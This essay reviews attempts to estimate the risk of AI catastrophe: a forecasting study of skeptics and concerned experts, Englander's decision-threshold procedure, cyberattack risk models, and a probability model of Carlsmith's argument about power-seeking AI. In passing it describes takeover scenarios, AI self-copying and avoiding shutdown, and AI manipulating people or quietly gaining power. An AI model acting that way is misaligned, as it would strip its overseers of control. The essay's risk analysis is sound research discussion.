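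The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

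This is a problem for the commenter's objection. The institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. A reader pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out something important, the concerned group's first point that survival requires many things to go right. Still, if experts remain this far apart after weeks of discussion, Englander's wide range is a reasonable description of expert opinion, though it doesn't help anyone decide which experts to believe.

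The participants disagreed less about the distant future. The concerned group's median chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within a thousand years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. These outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population, and very low well-being. Much of the dispute was about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

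### The 2023 statement and recent AI progress

In May 2023, Englander wrote in *My current take on existential AI risk* that he still didn't know whether catastrophe was extremely likely, extremely unlikely or in between, or whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. He favored policies that looked good from several perspectives. He also wanted much more funding to get experts to write up their arguments and discuss them in depth, and well-paid safety jobs for researchers who couldn't afford to leave work on AI capabilities. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since some of these proposals would fund researchers like him.

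He also warned that when an expert dismisses an argument, an outsider can't easily tell whether the reason is sound intuition or bias, and often it is both. People with deep knowledge of a field do develop good intuitions about which ideas deserve their time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers a partial check, because it asked AI experts how well they knew safety concepts such as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. The check is only partial because someone can recognize a term without having thought through the argument behind it.

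Events since then bear mainly on the first of Englander's two ranges, 10 to 40 years, which runs from about 2032 to 2062. The evaluation group METR tests AI models on tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities AI needs for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had originally found that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. In the update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At the original pace, that length would grow 64-fold in two more years, well before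 2032.

A 5% chance of human-level AI by 2062 is now hard to defend, and the window may start too late. But Englander's description included strategic planning and social manipulation, which coding tasks don't measure. The models METR tested also did worse when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

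The progress is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median skeptic already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Progress in many AI capabilities seemed unlikely to bring the two groups much closer to agreement on the risk.

### Refining an estimate only while it matters

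In August 2023, Englander posted a procedure for estimating the probability of doom, two days after he and his colleagues published a model that fitted a distribution to reviewers' estimates. He had first written it as a comment on the AI researcher Gary Marcus's blog. The procedure mostly follows standard risk assessment, but its first step is to identify the probability at which people would make a different decision. If they would do the same thing at 10% as at 90%, and the risk is certainly somewhere between the two, they don't need a better estimate.

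The analyst next estimates a rough range from a weighted combination of expert judgments, models and perhaps prediction markets. If the range crosses a threshold, the analyst asks whether further work is worthwhile. If so, the analyst divides the question into parts, takes each part to the people who know most about it, and repeats the process only for parts that could still change the decision.

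Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering a pause in AI development. The pause would cost 20 units and cut the risk of catastrophe in half, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. If the government simply compares expected costs, the pause is worthwhile when:

0.5 × *p* × 1,000 > 20, or *p* > 4%

The first rough range for *p* is 1% to 30%, which includes the threshold, so the analyst divides the question in two. The chance that HLMI arrives in the relevant period is 50% to 90%, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is 2% to 33%. Learning the first number exactly would not settle whether *p* is above the threshold. Even at 90%, *p* could be anywhere from 1.8% to about 30%.

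The analyst should therefore study the second number. If new evidence shows that it is at least 10%, the total is at least 0.5 × 10% = 5%, and the pause is worthwhile. The government can then decide without knowing whether the total is 5% or 30%.

The example depends on having a threshold, and Englander said finding one is much more difficult. Few people agree on how large the downsides of a pause would be or how much it would help. His own ranges are also so wide that almost any threshold would fall inside them.

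Englander was still working out how to weight the experts, and the choice can change the conclusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the two groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, which would be high enough to justify the hypothetical pause, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%, which would be too low.

The procedure also reverses the order of the MTAIR project, whose team tried to divide the whole problem into parts before anyone had specified a decision. If they had started from a decision, they would have known which parts they could skip.

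### From cruxes to ways of reasoning

Englander hoped to break the problem down by the experts' cruxes, but found it very hard to tell where they disagreed. In April 2024 he asked LessWrong's readers for theirs in *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* He defined a crux as a proposition that someone thinks is between 5% and 95% likely to be true, and whose truth or falsity would shift that person's estimate of existential catastrophe by at least 5%. A group of propositions could also count if they had that effect together.

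If the last 5% means percentage points, the definition works better for some people than for others. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% can't have a crux that lowers it, because it can't fall by 5 points. Something that raised the estimate to 3%, 25 times as high, wouldn't count as a crux either.

One reader was almost 90% confident that the strongest models would remain easy to correct, and would become much more worried if that proved false. Another thought many people gave low estimates because they considered only the first few years after human-level AI. This reader also said some people considered only whether an AI would do what its makers wanted, and not what those makers might do with it. These people are estimating different things, a confusion that Manheim's card sorting should have caught.

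Three weeks later, in *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, Englander suggested that some of the disagreement came from how people reason and make decisions. He named four differences:

- whether a chain of argument is enough to justify concern, or only experiments and proofs are;
- whether to rely on the details of the case or on how broadly similar cases turned out;
- how much to defer to other people's judgment;
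- how much risk to tolerate.

He was reporting impressions from his reading, not rigorous findings, but the Forecasting Research Institute had found something similar. In its study, the concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations of danger. One reader of the study suggested a simpler explanation, that people who predict a break with the past have to argue for it at length, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer.

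Epistemic modesty was Englander's own method in 2022. Later it was also a point of disagreement, though he wasn't fully convinced that the disagreement was substantive. He expected views to converge if everyone adopted it and to spread out if everyone rejected it. Risk tolerance raises a different problem because it affects the threshold for action. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about a pause, so better forecasting would not settle their argument. Englander's doctoral research on these questions was on hold by then because his grant had run out.

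### Many narrow questions or one direct question

Other researchers have since tried the numerical elicitation that MTAIR put off, applying it to the more concrete problem of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into steps and ask experts about each one. A typical question is how likely a certain kind of attacker is to complete a step with an AI model that can solve problems of a given difficulty. A simulation then combines the answers. The team presented nine such risk models in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* in 2026. A commenter asked whether it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask what damage they expected.

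One of the modelers replied that experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organizers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure themselves. The structure might also leave out something crucial, such as the possibility that attackers will try far more often once attacks become profitable, or that companies will improve their defenses once they start losing money.

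The modeler answered that a broad question hides disagreements too, because experts may be imagining different scenarios. Separate steps also show where the risk comes from, and so which safeguards might help most. But the modeler conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel the benefit of asking narrow questions, and that treating the steps as independent was a limitation. Five steps that each have a 50% chance of success have about a 3% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, and a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together.

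Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found similar doubts at a workshop of 22 experts. Participants were skeptical that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the detail could give a false sense of accuracy. They also said that few people know both a risk domain and AI well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some modelers have tried using language models as simulated experts, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. Nobody can check the estimates against past AI catastrophes either, because none has happened.

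Workshop participants favored building several models and comparing them. Even if the models gave very different totals, they might all show the same safeguard helping most, which would be enough for some decisions. The cyberattack modelers also wanted to ask narrow and broad questions and check the answers against each other, but they lacked the time and the money to pay enough cybersecurity experts. They were taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, the danger closest to Englander's subject.

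## The 2023 model that puts probabilities on AI catastrophe

In August 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander presented a probability model of AI catastrophe in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Anyone could open the model in a web browser and fill in their own estimates. It was part of MTAIR but covered only one argument, Joe Carlsmith's case about power-seeking AI. Englander and his colleagues used estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had already written down and didn't interview experts.

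They argue that people drift into advocacy when a subject is poorly understood, and that a model gives them specific assumptions to discuss instead. A good model should be transparent, so that someone who knows the subject but can't program can see its assumptions and calculations. It should be interactive, so that people can try other assumptions and policies. And it should show uncertainty as probability distributions, because a median outcome of survival is little comfort if there is a fair chance of extinction.

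The authors write that Analytica, the software MTAIR already used, strongly meets all of these requirements and is "fun to use." Lonnie Chrisman has an interest in that verdict, since he describes himself on his website as the lead architect of Analytica and the chief technology officer of Lumina Decision Systems, the company that makes it. Lumina lists him as its head of engineering and development.

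### The oil-platform precedent

As an example of a model settling a dispute, Martin and colleagues describe a project on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. California required companies to remove the platforms completely, and the alternative was to leave part of each one in the sea as an artificial reef. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. According to Martin and colleagues, a model focused the discussion on particular assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations agreed on the same plan.

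This was also a Lumina project. Its chief executive, Max Henrion, led the analysis, and Henrion et al. (2015) describe the Analytica model behind it. The model included how much each group cared about each objective, and the team tested what happened when those priorities changed. Bargaining probably helped too, since Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* reports that almost all the groups supported the plan after an addition that included an Ocean Conservation Fund.

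The legislature passed the plan almost unanimously as AB 2503, and the governor signed it in September 2010. But Hecht (2010) explains that the law only authorized the state to consider partial removal, and that opponents still doubted the environmental benefits. Lumina expected work on the first platforms to start in 2015. Willon (2021) reported in *Failures of California's first plan to stop offshore oil drilling cast shadow* that the program had failed and that platforms along the coast were still pumping. So the precedent is good evidence that a model can help people agree on a plan, but not that the plan will work.

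The oil dispute was probably also easier to model. Engineers can estimate the cost of removing a platform, and much of the argument was about how to weigh competing objectives. In the AI debate, people disagree about the probabilities themselves. The authors acknowledge that one AI expert will often say 15% where another says 80%, while meteorologists rarely differ that much about the chance of rain.

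### Carlsmith's six propositions

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, where he worked. He considers what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and are strategically aware, meaning they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He worries that such a system would seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

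His argument has six propositions about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each one on the assumption that those before it are true, so the overall probability is their product:

| Proposition | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
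| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every step. He treated the numbers as rough, since his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't include new estimates for the steps. The 2023 model starts from the original ones.

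AI progress since 2021 bears mainly on the first two propositions. Even if both were certain, the other four estimates would multiply to only 9.9%. To reach a much higher figure, someone would have to disagree with Carlsmith about how hard alignment is, or about whether people would stop a misaligned system in time.

Carlsmith also warns about multiplying many steps. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the result. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps. People may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, so the product is a lower bound. But using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith tried a three-step version with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is a weak check, since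 he had deliberately made his numbers consistent.

### Fitting a distribution to the reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked other AI safety researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities for each proposition. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9.15%, but the estimates varied enormously. A few reviewers have no overall estimate because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. Martin and colleagues doubted that anyone could base a credible decision on a single combined figure, so they also modeled the disagreement among reviewers.

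For each proposition, the model treats the reviewers' answers as a sample from a larger range of possible opinions and fits a logit-normal distribution to them. It first converts each probability *p* into its logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but a logit can be any number, so a normal distribution (a bell curve) can describe it. In an invented example, three reviewers answer 20%, 50% and 80%. Their logits are about −1.39, 0 and 1.39, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.39. Two standard deviations above the mean is a logit of 2.77, which converts back to 94%. Fitting the bell curve directly to the probabilities would put the same point at 110%, which is impossible.

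The reviewers' answers determine how wide each distribution is. The user can center it on the reviewers' median, one reviewer's answer, Carlsmith's answer or the user's own. The software then draws a value for each of the six propositions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times.

The article has two charts of the result, with different figures. Both use the reviewers' spread. The first centers it on the median of all the reviewers and shows about 10% of experts putting the chance of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% putting it above 27%. The second centers it on the median of "the selected reviewers," whom the article doesn't name, and shows half of the experts below 1% and 10% above 15%. A different choice of reviewers may explain the gap.

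The "experts" on both charts are simulated. Each is a set of six separate draws, so a simulated expert can give one step a high probability and the next a low one. Real reviewers may be more consistent, which may help explain why half the simulated experts are below 1% on the second chart when the real reviewers' median was 9.15%.

### Why wider uncertainty seems to lower the risk

A writer using the pseudonym Froolow had added this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's estimates and found that the estimated risk went down. Martin and colleagues reproduce the effect by widening the distributions around all six of Carlsmith's original numbers by the same amount. The median chance of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75% with the widest distributions on their chart.

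A smaller case shows what is happening. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance. The risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose the analyst is less sure, and thinks each probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each is still 0.5, but there are four equally likely combinations:

| First factor | Second factor | Risk if catastrophe needs both | Risk if survival needs both |
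|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | **0.09** | **0.91** |

In the third column, the median has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09, but the mean hasn't moved. One high value makes up for the three low ones. The general rule is:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

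E means the average, and cov, the covariance, measures how much the two factors rise and fall together. If the factors are independent, the covariance is zero, and the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however uncertain each factor is.

The mean is the right figure for a decision. If four coins land heads 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% of the time, someone who tosses one at random has a 25% chance of heads, which is the mean, although the median is only 9%. According to the paper, a decision maker can likewise reduce the whole distribution to its mean. The spread is still useful because it indicates how much new information might change the estimate.

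In the full model, the overall mean does fall very slightly. Widening the uncertainty around each answer while keeping its median fixed pulls its mean toward 50%, so the mean of a 95% answer falls and that of a 40% answer rises. Fixing the means instead keeps the overall mean level.

### Whether catastrophe or survival needs everything to happen

The last column of the table reverses the argument by treating the two factors as conditions for survival, both of which humanity needs. Wider uncertainty then raises the median risk from 0.75 to 0.91, again without changing the mean. In Carlsmith's argument, every step has to happen for there to be a catastrophe. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, instead lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and uncertainty about those makes the future look worse.

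Rewording Carlsmith's steps as their opposites doesn't change the result if each step gets a single probability and the probabilities stay consistent, but the wording may influence which probabilities people give. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report is framed around how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely, which may lead Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to underestimate the risk. If so, the 9.15% median is too low, and widening the spread around it would not correct the error.

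The authors are undecided about the framing. Soares's framing treats survival as a list of requirements, which leaves out the possibility that humanity muddles through, as it has with earlier threats. But many groups are working on advanced AI, and a mistake by any one of them might be enough to cause catastrophe. Someone who expects alignment to be extremely hard and AI to improve very quickly will find Soares's framing more natural. The authors suggest building a second model in which success requires several conditions, and comparing it with Carlsmith's.

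They also explain why uncertainty does change the answer to a similar problem, the Fermi paradox. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, but nobody has detected another civilization. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying several factors, much as Carlsmith multiplies his steps. In 2018, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put probability distributions on these factors and found that an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

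Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two factors of 10 give an estimate of 100 civilizations. If each factor is equally likely to be 0.1 or 19.9, the four products are 0.01, 1.99, 1.99 and 396.01. Their mean is still 100, but the number now has a 25% chance of being below one. The Fermi question is about that chance, which depends on how much of the distribution lies below one, while Carlsmith's question is about the probability of a single event, which depends on the mean.

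### Weighting the inside and outside views

Some skeptics can't point to a wrong step in Carlsmith's argument but distrust long, abstract arguments in general. Martin and colleagues account for this distrust by combining his steps, an inside view, with an outside view. Users score the outside-view arguments from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe), then choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's steps. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so a weight of 3 makes his steps count three times as much. Users can also give some reviewers more weight than others.

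The article discusses five considerations for the outside view:

- **Second species.** Humans displaced other animals because they were more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI could displace humans.
- **Reliability of existential-risk arguments.** Well-argued predictions of catastrophe haven't always come true. One reason may be "sleepwalk bias," the tendency to underestimate how hard other people will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about.
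- **Most important century.** If the danger is real, this may be the most important century in history, which seems unlikely to anyone who assumes they live at a random point in it. Holden Karnofsky argues that economic growth is already too fast to last more than a few thousand years, so the present is unusual anyway.
- **Accuracy of futurism.** Forecasts that rest on abstract concepts, with no feedback to correct them, may be unreliable.
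- **Accuracy of predictions about transformative technology.** People often overestimate how much a new technology will change. A team of superforecasters quoted in the article expected rapid AI progress to stall again this decade, but so far it hasn't.

These considerations mostly guide the user's judgment. Some appear in the diagram only as reminders, with dashed arrows that the calculation ignores. The user still has to turn these considerations into a score. The second-species argument raises the estimated risk, while the record of failed predictions lowers it.

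There is also a danger of counting the same doubts twice, because Carlsmith had already tried to "hazily incorporate" outside-view doubts into his numbers, including his sense that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. He had also considered the second-species argument and called it suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Humans can also influence how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

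### Objections from a workshop and the comments

A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* described a workshop about the model with research fellows from PIBBSS, an AI safety program. Participants thought "advanced capabilities" was too vague and wanted to divide it into measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which AI acquires these skills could matter. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. A system with dangerous technical skills but little understanding might still design and release a bioweapon.

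They also found the trillion-dollar step awkward. An AI might gain power legally as people give it more and more responsibility, or take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing a trillion dollars in damage. It also wasn't clear whether money spent on defense should count toward that total. A later comment suggested spelling out separate scenarios for each step, which would help, though a single damage threshold might still not suit every scenario.

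The alignment step also complicates estimates for the next two steps. Even if aligned systems are much harder to build, careful developers might have some and could use them to defend against a reckless competitor's system. Anyone estimating the next two steps therefore has to average over worlds with and without such defenders. Several participants wanted to split the alignment step into two questions: how hard aligned systems are to build, and how likely people are to build misaligned ones.

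Some of the risks they discussed don't involve an AI seeking power. Rapid technological or social change could end in catastrophe without any bad actor, much like the MTAIR map's "extreme Moloch." Carlsmith had explicitly excluded such cases, along with those in which people misuse AI, so neither his 5% nor the model's results are estimates of the total risk from AI.

Participants recommended giving the outside view as much weight as Carlsmith's steps, which is more than the model gives it by default, partly because market prices in 2023 didn't seem to reflect an expectation of transformative AI soon. They also worried that people would use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the first step, although a system could match humans on many tasks and still lack the strategic abilities Carlsmith describes. They considered APS systems less well understood than AGI. Another commenter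 disagreed, arguing that APS was also vague but at least concerned the abilities that make AI dangerous. The original commenter replied that they had meant to compare APS with particular AGI forecasts that use specific tests, and agreed that passing such tests isn't by itself much evidence about the risk of a takeover.

The model also has a more basic problem: it treats the six estimates as independent, though its authors acknowledge that they probably aren't. They reply that independence within the model is enough to explain why its mean stays level, which is correct but doesn't make the mean accurate. In the two-factor example, if both factors are always high or low together, the product is either 0.81 or 0.01, and the mean risk rises from 0.25 to 0.41. Someone who thinks alignment is harder than expected may also think a misaligned system would be harder to stop, so correlations like this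 could raise the full model's result too.

The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that people worried about AI had never produced a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and the commenters also discussed whether this was the kind he wanted. One commenter thought it might qualify, because it follows a chain of causes and could take its first estimates from technical models. Another expected Cowen to want a model of the incentives of AI labs, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves, and to regard expert probabilities as survey results. The first replied that mathematical models are the wrong tool for some of these questions, and that anyone who wanted the odds of a war with China would ask experts and run war games.
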